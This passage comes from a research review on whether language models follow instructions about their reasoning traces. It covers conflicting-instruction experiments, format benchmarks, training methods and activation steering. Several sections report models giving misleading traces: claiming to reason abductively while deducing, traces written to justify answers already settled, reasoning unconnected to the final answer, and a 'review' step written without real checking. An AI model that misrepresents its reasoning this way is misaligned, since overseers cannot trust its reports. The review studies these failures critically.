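The abstract of the April version stated that sensibility does not strictly determine accuracy. The May abstract drops this claim, and the results section calls sensibility the "primary determinant" of accuracy. Both statements can be true, since suitable reasoning can help on average while models still get many answers right without it. The April wording is safer because these comparisons do not establish that the kind of reasoning caused the difference. The models' own behaviour determined which category each response fell into, and a confusing question might make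 a model both more likely to fall back on the instruction and more likely to answer wrongly.

It is better to compare accuracy by instruction, because the researchers chose the instructions. Averaging their figures over the eight models gives the following:

| Dataset | Suitable reasoning | Told to deduce | Told to use induction | Told to use abduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Deduction | 73.6% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
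| SPR | Induction | 66.6% | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| αNLI | Abduction | 67.2% | 70.3% | 74.1% |

An unsuitable instruction lowered scores on FOLIO by about four points, far less than the gap between categories, partly because models usually did not follow it. On SPR, the supposedly suitable instruction produced the lowest average score and was not the best for any of the eight models. On αNLI, the suitable instruction's lead comes entirely from the two Olmo models, which scored 25 and 33 per cent when told to deduce. Guessing between the two options would give 50 per cent, so these models probably often failed to choose either. This may be because each option is a possible middle for a story, and neither follows with certainty from the beginning and end.

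The three instructions are about equally long and demanding, so the four-point loss on FOLIO is more likely to come from the mismatch than from an instruction competing with the problem for the model's limited resources. But Tan and colleagues compare the three instructions only with direct answering, and not with reasoning without instructions on how to reason, so their experiment would not reveal a loss common to all three.

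Gemini 3 Flash was about equally accurate in all three categories on every dataset except FOLIO. Tan and colleagues suggest that its traces may mainly justify answers it reached by other means. But a model that relies on its traces could also reach the right answer through an inductive trace one time and an abductive one the next. Editing the traces, as Lanham and colleagues did, would test more directly whether the model relies on them.

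### Confidence

Tan and colleagues also looked for signs of conflict outside the text of the trace. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer was true or false and took the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. They pooled the results for the six open-weight models (those whose parameters are public) and separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Answer | Compliant traces | Non-compliant traces | Difference |
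|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.7116 | 0.6937 | 0.0179 |
| Wrong | 0.5664 | 0.4831 | 0.0833 |

Both differences are statistically significant, but the one for right answers is tiny. For wrong answers, Tan and colleagues report a difference of 0.0833 and an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.12. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because together they imply a standard deviation of about 0.69, and scores between 0 and 1 cannot have one above 0.5. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary.

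They conclude that models stay aware of an instruction even when they reason in another way. The numbers show only that compliance goes with slightly higher confidence. If the shares in the first table hold for these six models, about 63 per cent of the compliant responses came from prompts with no conflict, while nearly all the non-compliant ones came from prompts with a conflict. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of obeying with the effect of having no conflict in the prompt. Comparing compliant and non-compliant responses to conflicting prompts alone would separate the two effects. Pooling the models could also produce a gap in confidence if the most compliant models happened to be the most confident. And because the instruction was still in the conversation when the model rated its answer, it may have given a lower rating because it had broken the instruction rather than because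 it doubted the answer.

Higher confidence isn't necessarily good either. The confidence gap was larger for wrong answers, so models that followed the instruction were more confident in their mistakes.

### Open and masked departures

A model may depart from an instruction openly or while appearing to follow it. In the Missoula example, the departure was masked, because Llama-3.3-70B called its reasoning abduction but deduced the answer from a premise. It compared no hypotheses and only checked that no other premise contradicted the one it used.

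Tan and colleagues take this to mean that the model knows the instruction is inappropriate and hides its true reasoning by pretending to comply. This interpretation seems too strong. Language models often repeat the wording of a prompt, and the model may have done so here without detecting that the instruction was inappropriate. The trace is misleading even if the model isn't hiding anything.

The four outcomes don't separate open departures from masked ones. Suppose four models receive the Missoula question with the instruction to reason abductively:

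| What the model does | Kind of departure | Outcome it counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Writes that the premises settle the matter, so abduction is unnecessary, and deduces | Open | Sensible but not compliant |
| Deduces without mentioning the instruction | Silent | Sensible but not compliant |
| Announces abduction, then visibly deduces | Masked, but detectable | Sensible but not compliant |
| Writes a convincing comparison of hypotheses after copying the answer from a premise | Fully masked | Compliant but not sensible |

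The first three cases all fall into the largest category, which makes up 43.5 per cent of responses, but Tan and colleagues do not report how many were of each kind. Users can see from an open departure that the model rejected the instruction, whereas a masked one misleads them about how it reached the answer. The fourth case, like the parcel case, would be counted as obedience, so the rate at which models reasoned as instructed could be lower than 28 per cent.

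Research on conflicting instructions suggests that models often don't mention the conflict. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models requests whose constraints contradicted each other. When models were asked to detect the conflicts, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with average scores of 91.5 and 87.3 per cent on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. But when models simply had to carry out the request, they rarely told the user about a conflict or asked for clarification. The study's preprint, *ConInstruct* (2025), added a prompt asking models to point out conflicts. They did so, but they also asked for clarification when there was no conflict. These results are only indirect evidence about Tan and colleagues' models, because the conflicts were between two constraints rather than between an instruction and the nature of the problem.

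### How far to trust the categories

The results depend on the two models used as judges. To check them, two people labelled 360 responses by their dominant kind of reasoning, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-5.1, which judged every model except itself, matched these labels 89 per cent of the time (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84). Gemini 3 Flash, which judged GPT-5.1, matched them 88 per cent of the time (kappa was 0.83).

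This agreement is good enough to make the main finding fairly safe, because random errors of this size could not turn a preference for obeying into a 65 to 28 split the other way. The smaller categories are less reliable. The judges' error rate is about twice the share of responses that were neither sensible nor compliant, so many of those could be mislabelled. Some errors also favour a particular outcome. For example, Gemini 3 Flash often confused abduction with induction. If GPT-5.1 was told to use induction on a story but reasoned abductively, this error would cause a sensible departure to be labelled as unsuitable obedience.

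A deeper problem is the assumption that each question has one right kind of reasoning. To continue a sequence of numbers, a model has to infer a rule, which is induction, and then apply it, which is deduction. Tan and colleagues' inductive instruction includes both steps. They label only the dominant kind of reasoning, but researchers don't agree on the labels. Liu and colleagues call it abduction when a model writes down a rule from examples before making predictions, so by their definitions a typical SPR trace might comply with an instruction to reason abductively.

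Other researchers build tasks that require several types of reasoning at once. The questions in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) combine induction and abduction in fictional worlds. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) introduces a puzzle in which a model must find actions that turn one board into another. Working out the next board after an action is deduction, using patterns that hold across combinations of actions is induction, and inferring the actions from the two boards is abduction. An instruction to use only one of these would be hard to follow, and it would be unclear which one suited the task. Tan and colleagues list questions that combine several types of reasoning as future work.

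Some of their instructions were also hard to follow literally. The deductive instruction tells the model that it has been given a general rule, but an SPR question contains only a sequence of numbers, so the model may have to look for the rule first. Tan and colleagues describe the models as prioritising sensibility over compliance, but part of this apparent preference may come from instructions that didn't fit the questions. To rule this out, a study would need to give models problems they can solve by either kind of reasoning and instruct them to use the less natural one.

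The April version tested Qwen3 only with its thinking mode off. In the revision, turning it on made the models more sensible and less compliant, and the larger Olmo thinking model was also less compliant. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), reasoning models similarly kept to a familiar way of reasoning on mathematics and puzzles, even though they were able to follow the unusual instruction they were given. The revision's detailed accuracy figures do not include the thinking versions, so it is unclear whether being more sensible also makes them more accurate.

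### When the conversation competes with the instruction

An instruction can also conflict with earlier turns in a conversation. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, told 13 models to answer every question in a certain way, then inserted between 1 and 50 turns in which the assistant appeared to have answered differently. For example, the user asks for the answer "USA" to every question, but the assistant answers "EU" in each inserted turn. The researchers then asked a new question and checked whether the model followed the instruction or the pattern. They ran 420 trials for each model and instruction.

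On average, models followed the instruction 27 per cent of the time when it required a fixed phrase and 43 per cent when it required a fuller task, such as translating into Russian when the earlier turns were in French. Rates varied widely between models. For fixed phrases, the rate was 99 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and 1 per cent for Qwen3 235B. Models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, did not predict how often they followed the instruction.

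The fuller tasks seem to have been easier because their outputs were more varied. In a follow-up with three models, Camassa and Shiller asked for a one-word classification of each question, which requires understanding the question but produces repetitive answers. The pattern swayed the models about as easily as it had with fixed phrases. When told to ignore the question and write random facts, the models resisted the pattern at least as well as on the fuller tasks.

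Compliance also depended on the content of the instruction. Models followed an order to say "I love being helpful" 32 per cent of the time and an order to say "I hate being helpful" 18 per cent of the time. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed fixed-phrase instructions 87 per cent of the time when they agreed with its trained values or with the facts, and 6 per cent of the time when they didn't. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that models nearly always used the instructed reasoning when it suited the task but usually didn't when it was unsuitable. In both experiments, compliance scores may be high partly because models were told to do what they would have done anyway.

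Reasoning before the answer had opposite effects in the two studies. Camassa and Shiller compared two models with and without it:

| Model | Fixed phrases, without reasoning | With reasoning | Fuller tasks, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 64% | 57% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 68% | 4% | 60% |

They give GPT-5.2's fixed-phrase score without reasoning as 10 per cent elsewhere in the paper, but the gain is large from either baseline. Reasoning therefore made these models more compliant, while thinking mode made Qwen3 less so. Reasoning may help a model work out the appropriate response. After a run of wrong answers, that usually means returning to the user's instruction. In a logic problem with an unsuitable instruction, it means reasoning in the way that fits the problem. With so few models, this is only a guess. The two studies also measured different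 things, because Camassa and Shiller scored only the final output and Tan and colleagues scored the trace.

In three traces, Hermes-4 70B reasoned before answering but still failed to follow the instruction. In one, the model was supposed to translate questions into Russian. It noticed that the earlier answers were in French, decided after much hesitation that the user must have made a mistake, and wrote French. It gave its reason for departing from the instruction, so a reader can follow the argument even if they disagree. In another, the model had to say that it hated being helpful. It supposed that its programming prevented negative statements, and said that it loved being helpful. In the last, it concluded that it should correct the earlier mistakes and that its response should be "USA", then answered "EU".

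The last trace shows that reasoning can be controlled without being faithful. The model reasoned sensibly and as instructed, but something else produced its answer. A study that scored only the trace would count this as a success.

Camassa and Shiller also asked the models to predict, just before the final question, whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5 per cent of the time in the fixed-phrase tests, but mostly because models that nearly always copied the pattern predicted that they would. Llama 3.3 70B predicted in 14 per cent of cases that it would follow the instruction, but followed it in 93 per cent. Asking for a prediction sometimes changed the models' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction 41 per cent of the time without a prediction and 14 per cent after making one.

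## Benchmarks of instruction following in the trace and in the answer

Benchmarks of format instructions don't need a judge model, so researchers can compare many models cheaply. They test only control of format, but much of the evidence for a conflict between reasoning and control comes from them. The two main benchmarks date from May and October 2025. Results from 2026 support some of their findings and contradict others.

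### Six instructions about the trace

Kwon and colleagues built ReasonIF, the later of the two benchmarks, from 300 questions in school mathematics, competition mathematics and science. Each question comes with one of six instructions about the trace. The last column of the table below is a rough estimate of how often a model would pass if it ignored the instruction and reasoned in English as usual.

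| Instruction | Questions | Estimated pass rate when ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Reason only in a given language | 52 | 27% |
| Stay under a word limit | 53 | up to 20% |
| End with a given disclaimer | 49 | 0% |
| Write in JSON, a structured data format | 47 | 0% |
| Use capital letters only | 43 | 0% |
| Use no commas | 56 | close to 0% |

The figure for language is high because 14 of the 52 instructions require English. Altogether, a model that ignored every instruction would pass about 25 of the 300 questions, or 8 per cent.

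The estimate for word limits may be too high for most models. According to the main text, each model's limit is the 20th percentile of its own trace lengths, but according to the appendix, all the limits in the dataset come from GPT-OSS-120B, because it usually writes the shortest traces. If so, the 20 per cent figure holds only for GPT-OSS-120B. A model with longer traces would rarely meet the limit by chance, so if it ignored instructions, its pass rate on the whole benchmark would be closer to 5 per cent.

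The six open-weight models in the study followed 15.6 per cent of the instructions on average, so roughly a third to a half of that score requires no control. All six scored zero on the JSON and capital-letter instructions. The best model, Qwen3-235B, followed 25 per cent of instructions overall.

Models did far better when the prompt told them to write out their reasoning in the answer and follow the same instructions there. The average score was 57.3 per cent. Qwen3-235B scored 78.7 per cent, and GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON instruction 75 per cent of the time. The models could therefore often produce reasoning in the required format, but didn't do so in the trace.

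Kwon and colleagues tested whether the prompt's wording was partly responsible for the noncompliance. It told models to format their "reasoning" without saying that this meant the trace, so a model could have applied the format only to its explanation in the answer. Compliance hardly changed when they gave three models a prompt that named the markers enclosing the trace. They suspect that the cause is training, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers mostly regardless of what the trace looks like.

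Models also got a second attempt after being told that their first trace had broken the instruction. Compliance rose by about 17 points on average but stayed below 45 per cent for every model. The gain was largest for word limits, but models often wrote shorter traces on the second attempt anyway, so some models probably met the limit without trying to.

Instructions about which language to reason in were easier for some models to follow. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the language it was told to use. The lowest score was just over 27 per cent, which a model could get by following only the instructions to reason in English. A user who doesn't read English has good reason to ask for a trace in another language, but may get fewer correct answers if the model reasons less well in it. These results don't show whether this happens, because they compare accuracy between sets of questions, not between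 instructions.

As in the conflict experiments, some of these instructions ask for what a model would have done anyway. *Harness-IF* (2026) measures how much this matters in coding agents, which are models that write and edit software. All twelve models followed a smaller share of the rules that opposed their usual behaviour than of the rules overall, with an average gap of 5.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model, followed 85.9 per cent of the rules overall but 78.6 per cent of those that opposed its usual behaviour.

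### Compliance on harder questions

Kwon and colleagues also argue that models follow instructions about the trace less often as questions get harder. For each model, they computed the correlation between accuracy and compliance across the benchmark's five sets of questions. The correlation was positive for all six models, with an average of 0.78. In the main text they give the highest value as 0.863, for Qwen3-235B, but in the appendix they list 0.928 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.991 for GPT-OSS-20B.

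This is weak evidence. Each correlation is based on five points, so it must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and only two of the six do. The models also answered the same 300 questions with the same instructions, and each set of questions has only about ten instructions of each type. If an easy set happened to get more of the easy instructions, all six correlations would rise together. Longer traces explain part of the pattern for some models. Adjusting for length lowers the correlation from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1.

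MathIF, which Fu and colleagues released in May 2025, has more problems in most of its sets and shows a similar pattern for instructions about the answer. Qwen3-32B followed all its instructions on 73 per cent of school problems but only 18 per cent of problems from AIME, a difficult American competition. However, OlympicCoder-32B did so on 37 per cent of the school problems and 38 per cent of the AIME problems, so hard problems don't reduce compliance in every model. Both studies capped generation at 16,384 tokens. A model that reached this limit on a hard problem could fail both the problem and the instruction, which would produce some of the correlation between difficulty and lower compliance even if difficulty had no direct effect.

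### Scoring several constraints at once

MathIF contains 420 mathematical problems, a third with one constraint, a third with two and a third with three. The constraints apply to the answer, though *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) later used the benchmark to score the trace as well.

Fu and colleagues use two measures of compliance. Hard accuracy counts a response only if it meets every constraint, and soft accuracy is the share of constraints it meets. Suppose a problem asks for an answer that is under 500 words, has no commas and ends with "Any other questions?" If a model writes 300 words, ends with the right phrase and uses one comma, its soft accuracy is 2/3 and its hard accuracy is 0. The response could still be correct, because correctness is scored separately and depends only on whether the mathematical answer is right.

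Of the 23 models, Qwen3-14B had the highest hard accuracy, at 50.71 per cent, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct had the lowest, at 7.62 per cent. Size mattered less than one might expect, since Qwen3-4B complied more often than a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

Fu and colleagues suggest that extra constraints may help models follow each one, because soft accuracy often rose with the number of constraints. Qwen3-14B's soft accuracy was 64 per cent with one constraint, 61 per cent with two and 77 per cent with three. But the problems with three constraints used only 15 combinations, so the constraints in them may have been easier.

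*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations of four to ten user turns containing one to three format constraints, and scored the final response. It includes only tasks that a strong model solved while the benchmark was being built. The share of responses that met every constraint fell from 33.4 per cent with one constraint to 20.5 per cent with two and 12.5 per cent with three. The share of individual constraints that models met stayed between 33 and 40 per cent, so responses failed more often mainly because there were more constraints to miss. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all the constraints in only 48.4 per cent of tasks.

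### Testing the trade-off

Fu and colleagues sorted four models' responses by whether the answer was correct and whether it met the constraints. Fewer responses succeeded at both than at only one, which they took as a sign that models often sacrifice one goal for the other.

However, such groups would be small even if compliance and correctness were unrelated. Qwen3-0.6B complied on 27.86 per cent of problems and answered 32.14 per cent correctly. If the two were independent, it would do both on about 9 per cent of problems (0.2786 × 0.3214). The table gives the same calculation for all four models.

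| Model | Both, if independent | Correct only, if independent | Compliant only, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 23.2% | 18.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.4% | 26.2% | 11.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 7.0% | 44.9% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.1% | 28.4% | 14.1% |

If correctness and compliance were independent, success at both would be rarer than correctness alone for any model that complies less than half the time, and rarer than compliance alone for any model that solves fewer than half the problems. Three of the four models meet both conditions. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B solved slightly more than half, so independence predicts that its "both" group would be larger than its compliance-only group, but only by about two of the 420 problems. The small "both" group is therefore no evidence of a trade-off between correctness and compliance.

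A better test would compare how often a model is correct when it follows the instructions and when it doesn't, on problems of similar difficulty. If difficulty varied, easy problems could hide a real trade-off, because models tend to both follow instructions and answer correctly on them.

Across the 23 models, the correlation between hard accuracy and correctness is 0.65, which is evidence against a trade-off between them. The correlation is 0.77 when correctness is measured on the same problems without constraints. Larger models tend to do better on both, but size doesn't fully explain the correlation, which is still 0.67 among the nine smallest models and 0.75 among the seven medium-sized ones. It disappears among the seven largest (−0.17). For example, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B solved 68 per cent of the problems with constraints and Qwen3-32B solved 70 per cent, but they complied with the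 constraints 15 and 44 per cent of the time, respectively.

These correlations show that a model can be relatively good at both, but they can't rule out a trade-off within each model. A developer with better data and more computing power may improve both abilities, even if improving one of them further in any given model would weaken the other. To test for such a trade-off, researchers have to change a single model.

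### Training that rewards only correct answers

Fu and colleagues trained four small models on mathematics, using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, and reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning examples were 18,000 long traces from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, that had led to correct answers. Compliance fell most in Qwen2.5-7B. The mathematics scores are averages over five benchmarks.

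| Training | Hard accuracy on MathIF | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95% | 13.59% |
| Fine-tuning on long traces | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.62% | 32.82% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48% | 28.39% |
| Reinforcement learning with a small format reward | 14.52% | 24.80% |

Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning more than doubled the mathematics score but cut compliance from 67 of the 420 problems to 32, a drop too large to be chance. The other three models complied on only 9 or 10 per cent of problems before training and lost at most about two percentage points, or nine problems, which could easily be noise.

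The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off. The format reward gave the model a small bonus for marking its reasoning off from its answer. With it, the mathematics score rose by 11 points and compliance fell by less than 2. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same reward raised both scores, though compliance by only one point.

None of these runs rewarded compliance with the constraints. They show that a model can lose an ability that its training neglects, but not that better reasoning requires worse compliance. Some published reasoning models also follow instructions less well than the models they were built from. On IFEval, a widely used benchmark of format instructions, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 90 per cent and the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it scored 79 per cent. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 81 per cent, and s1-32B, a reasoning model built on it, scored 58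 per cent. These losses are substantial, but they don't show what would have happened if training had rewarded both abilities.

Training a reasoning model to follow instructions can raise its compliance. *LsrIF* (2026) reports that such training improved a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 by 9.8 points on IFEval. To establish a real trade-off between compliance and correctness, an experiment would have to reward both and still find that gains in one reduced the other.

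### Longer traces and repeated instructions

Fu and colleagues also tested their idea that long traces make models lose track of their instructions, and found lower compliance in responses with longer traces. This correlation alone is weak evidence for the idea, because hard problems lead to longer traces and may reduce compliance in some other way.

They then lengthened the traces. Whenever a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Soft accuracy on school problems fell steadily as they increased the number of additions from two to eight. The problems stayed the same, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. But a model that has to keep going after finishing a problem may also reach a different or messier answer, so the drop needn't come from forgetting the instruction.

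In a third experiment, they trained the same model with reinforcement learning and varied the longest response that could earn a reward.

| Longest rewarded response | Hard accuracy on MathIF | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.14% | 36.13% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05% | 28.73% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43% | 36.32% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91% | 40.03% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29% | 39.82% |

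Models generally complied more often when trained with shorter length limits and did better at mathematics with longer ones, though neither trend was completely consistent. Compliance at the shortest and longest limits differed by 20 problems out of 420. This suggests an effect but does not establish one, because there was only one training run at each length.

If distance from the instruction is the problem, repeating the instruction just before the answer should help. When Fu and colleagues added "Wait" and a copy of the constraints at the end of the trace, Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.81 to 59.29 per cent, but its correctness fell from 70.00 to 63.81 per cent. This is probably an improvement for a user who needs both, because if compliance and correctness were independent, the share of responses with both would rise from 31 to 38 per cent.

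The two weaker models gained less compliance and lost more correctness. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model gained 4.5 points in compliance and lost 9 in correctness. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B gained only 1 point in soft accuracy and lost 22 in correctness. If compliance and correctness competed for the same resources, such a small gain in compliance should not come with so large a loss in correctness. It seems more likely that the interruption itself disrupted the model's reasoning. Adding "Wait" and an irrelevant sentence of the same length would have tested this.

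### Whether reasoning first helps with the answer

In May 2025, *When Thinking Fails* compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas the experiments described so far compare longer traces with shorter ones. It tested 15 models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a benchmark whose instructions combine several dependent requirements. Most were ordinary models that reasoned only when prompted to.

Reasoning lowered compliance for nearly every model on IFEval and for every model on ComplexBench. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2 to 59.0 per cent on IFEval, but some stronger models lost much less. DeepSeek-V3 lost 0.9 points on IFEval and 0.1 on ComplexBench, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.4 and 2.8. In contrast to Fu and colleagues, the study found no meaningful relation between reasoning length and compliance.

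A review of more than 1,500 responses showed that the effects of reasoning were more mixed than the averages suggested. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to repeat the user's request and then propose a name for a fashion company in double angle brackets. It did both with reasoning, but left out the request without it. Reasoning often helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with exact requirements about words, such as using the letter q six times. It tended to hurt when a model focused on the content and missed a simple limit, or when it added something helpful that the instruction ruled out, such as an English translation in a response meant to be entirely in another language.

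The study tried four remedies on the models that reasoned:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Show the model a few corrected examples | Small gains for some models, and losses of more than 20 points on IFEval for several Llama models |
| Have the model review and revise its response | The best remedy for about half the models on IFEval, but often harmful on ComplexBench |
| Let the model decide whether to reason | Moderate gains on IFEval and gains for every model on ComplexBench |
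| Train a separate classifier to decide whether the model should reason | Gains for nearly every model on both benchmarks |

The study recommends the classifier as the most consistent remedy, but its gains are measured against always reasoning. For 10 of the 13 models with listed IFEval scores, the classifier did worse than never reasoning, though the comparison is approximate because half of the examples were used to train it. Review and revision beat no reasoning for 7 of the 13. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.6 per cent without reasoning, 57.7 with it, and 74.3 when it also checked its response. This suggests that the benefit of reasoning for compliance depends on whether the model uses it to check the constraints.

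More recent models seem to do this better. Xu and colleagues compared reasoning settings on their format constraints in three open-weight models:

| Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.7% | 23.1% |

The gain was larger than the 7 points or so added by increasing model size from 4 to 27 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues think reasoning lets a model plan its response around the constraints and check it before answering.

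Both the models and the tasks differ from those in *When Thinking Fails*, so it is unclear which explains the reversal. The newer models were trained to reason, while most of the older ones were only prompted to. The newer constraints also require great precision, such as putting a keyword at an exact position in the text, and reasoning helped even the older models with similar requirements.

These results also weaken the explanation based on distance. With thinking on, the Qwen3.5 models wrote 5,300 to 6,100 tokens per response instead of about 700, but complied more often. Models also met constraints from the first turn of a conversation as often as those from the last. A few thousand extra tokens evidently don't make a current model less likely to follow its instructions, although earlier turns aren't the same as a reasoning trace and much longer conversations may give different results.

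### Training models to follow instructions about the trace

If models ignore instructions about the trace mainly because training rarely covers them, training on such instructions should help. Kwon and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-20B. They edited the model's own traces so that nearly all followed the instructions, then fine-tuned the model on them. Simple rules removed commas or capitalised letters, while a second language model translated or shortened traces.

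After training on 238 examples, compliance rose from 11 to 27 per cent and accuracy fell from 77 to 73 per cent. That fall is 12 questions out of 300, which could be chance. After further training, on 953 examples in total, compliance reached 44 per cent and accuracy fell to 68 per cent, which is less likely to be chance. Kwon and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to overfitting, meaning that the model adapted too closely to training examples unlike the test questions.

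A later study, *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), achieved much higher compliance with little loss of performance in mathematics. The researchers let Qwen3-32B write a trace, found the first place where it broke the instruction, and replaced a few words there. The model then continued from the corrected text, and they repeated the process until the trace complied. They trained the model mainly on the replacements, which averaged less than two tokens. For instance, if the instruction was to reason in Chinese, the model might need only a few corrections before it continued in Chinese by itself. It might then also write its answer in Chinese, which needed another correction if the answer was meant to be in English.

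They compared two versions of this method with three other methods. The mathematics scores below come from 400 olympiad-level problems. One of the new instructions is to compare two approaches before choosing between them.

| Training | ReasonIF compliance | Compliance with new kinds of instruction | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitate the whole edited trace | 40% | 5% | 61% |
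| Imitate traces by GPT-5 | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards compliance | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Learn from a fixed set of edits | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Learn from new edits as the model improves | 97% | 34% | 59% |

In the last row, compliance with the original instructions rose by 84 points and the mathematics score fell by 2, which is about the variation between training runs. Imitating GPT-5 lowered the mathematics score by 18 points. The loss in mathematics therefore depended heavily on the training method, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two abilities are fundamentally opposed. The reinforcement learning run is also a useful comparison for those of Fu and colleagues, because it rewarded compliance instead of correct answers and the mathematics score hardly fell.

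However, Yakovleva and colleagues tested mathematical performance without any instruction about the trace. Their results show that training for control needn't damage a model's ability to solve problems, but not whether the model solves fewer problems while following an instruction, which is what MathIF measures. The last column also doesn't show how robust the control is. The model that followed 97 per cent of familiar instructions followed only a third of the new ones, so much of what it learned was specific to the six types of instruction used in training.

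They also taught the model a more substantial procedure of drafting a response, reviewing it against a constraint and revising it if necessary. For single constraints of types seen in training, the procedure raised the answer's compliance from 85 to 96 per cent. For other types, it did not improve compliance on average. The trained model followed the procedure in 92 per cent of responses, but it detected and revised only 18 per cent of 631 first drafts that broke a constraint, and 62 per cent of those revisions succeeded. In most of the other cases, the trace still contained a review, as instructed, which a reader could easily take as a sign that the model had checked its work properly.

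## Steering through internal activations

Activation steering changes a model's internal activations but not its parameters, so the model returns to its original behaviour when the researcher turns steering off. Tan and colleagues hope it could improve controllability, faithfulness and generalisation, but most experiments have tried to improve only one of the three.

### Probes and steering vectors

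A language model passes each token through a series of layers. It keeps a list of several thousand numbers for the token, called the residual stream, and each layer reads these numbers and adds its output to them. Most probes and steering vectors use the values after one particular layer.

A linear probe tests whether activations carry some piece of information, such as whether a response will comply with its instruction. The researcher records activations from many responses, labels each response, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

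probability of "complies" = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the activation and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the probe also labels new responses correctly, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, though the model may not use it.

A steering vector is meant to change what the model does. Tan and colleagues build theirs by contrastive activation addition, which has four steps:

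1. Collect pairs of responses to the same question q, one that shows the behaviour (r⁺) and one that doesn't (r⁻).
2. Run the model over both responses and record the activations at a chosen layer L.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first and average the differences over the whole set of pairs, D.
4. While the model writes a new response, multiply this average by a number μ and add it to the activation at layer L for every token.

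v = (1/|D|) × Σ [a_L(q, r⁺) − a_L(q, r⁻)]

steered activation = a + μv

Suppose, for illustration, that an activation had only two numbers and that there were two pairs of responses.

| Pair | Compliant response | Non-compliant response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | (4, 3) |
| Average | | | (3, 1) |

The steering vector is (3, 1). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −2 uses only the first number and classifies all four responses correctly. If the activation during a new response is (1, 2), the probe's score is −1, which gives a 27 per cent probability of compliance. Steering with μ = 1 moves the activation to (4, 3) and raises the probability to 88 per cent. Steering with μ = −1 instead moves the activation to (−2, 1) and lowers the probability to 2 per cent.

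These probabilities change by arithmetic alone, so the change is not evidence that the model will behave differently. Steering also raises the second number, which the probe ignores. If that number helped the model put its answer in the required format, steering for compliance could also disrupt the format.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found information in a model's activations that they could read with probes but not reliably use for steering. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters on a puzzle in which it combines given numbers to reach a target and can undo a step. For example, to reach 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, a trace computes 6 × 75 = 450, undoes that step, and then finds 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. Probes could predict early in a trace whether the final answer would be right, and by the end their AUROC was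 about 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct trace above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. However, none of the three kinds of steering vector they tested consistently improved the model's reasoning, even though they had optimised one kind directly to make correct answers more likely. Larger models may behave differently.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, trained probes that predicted a model's final answer before the model began its trace. Steering along the probes' directions changed more than half of the answers. This is worrying for faithfulness, because a model that has largely settled on an answer in advance may use its trace only to justify that answer. But the steering may have changed the answers by changing the trace, so the result doesn't show that the trace was irrelevant.

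### What a model encodes about its instructions

Tan and colleagues used probes to find out why models often ignored instructions to use an unsuitable kind of reasoning. For each response, they averaged the activations over the question's tokens and trained a separate probe at every layer. The probes predicted which kind of reasoning the prompt had demanded, which kind the judge model found in the trace, and whether the two matched.

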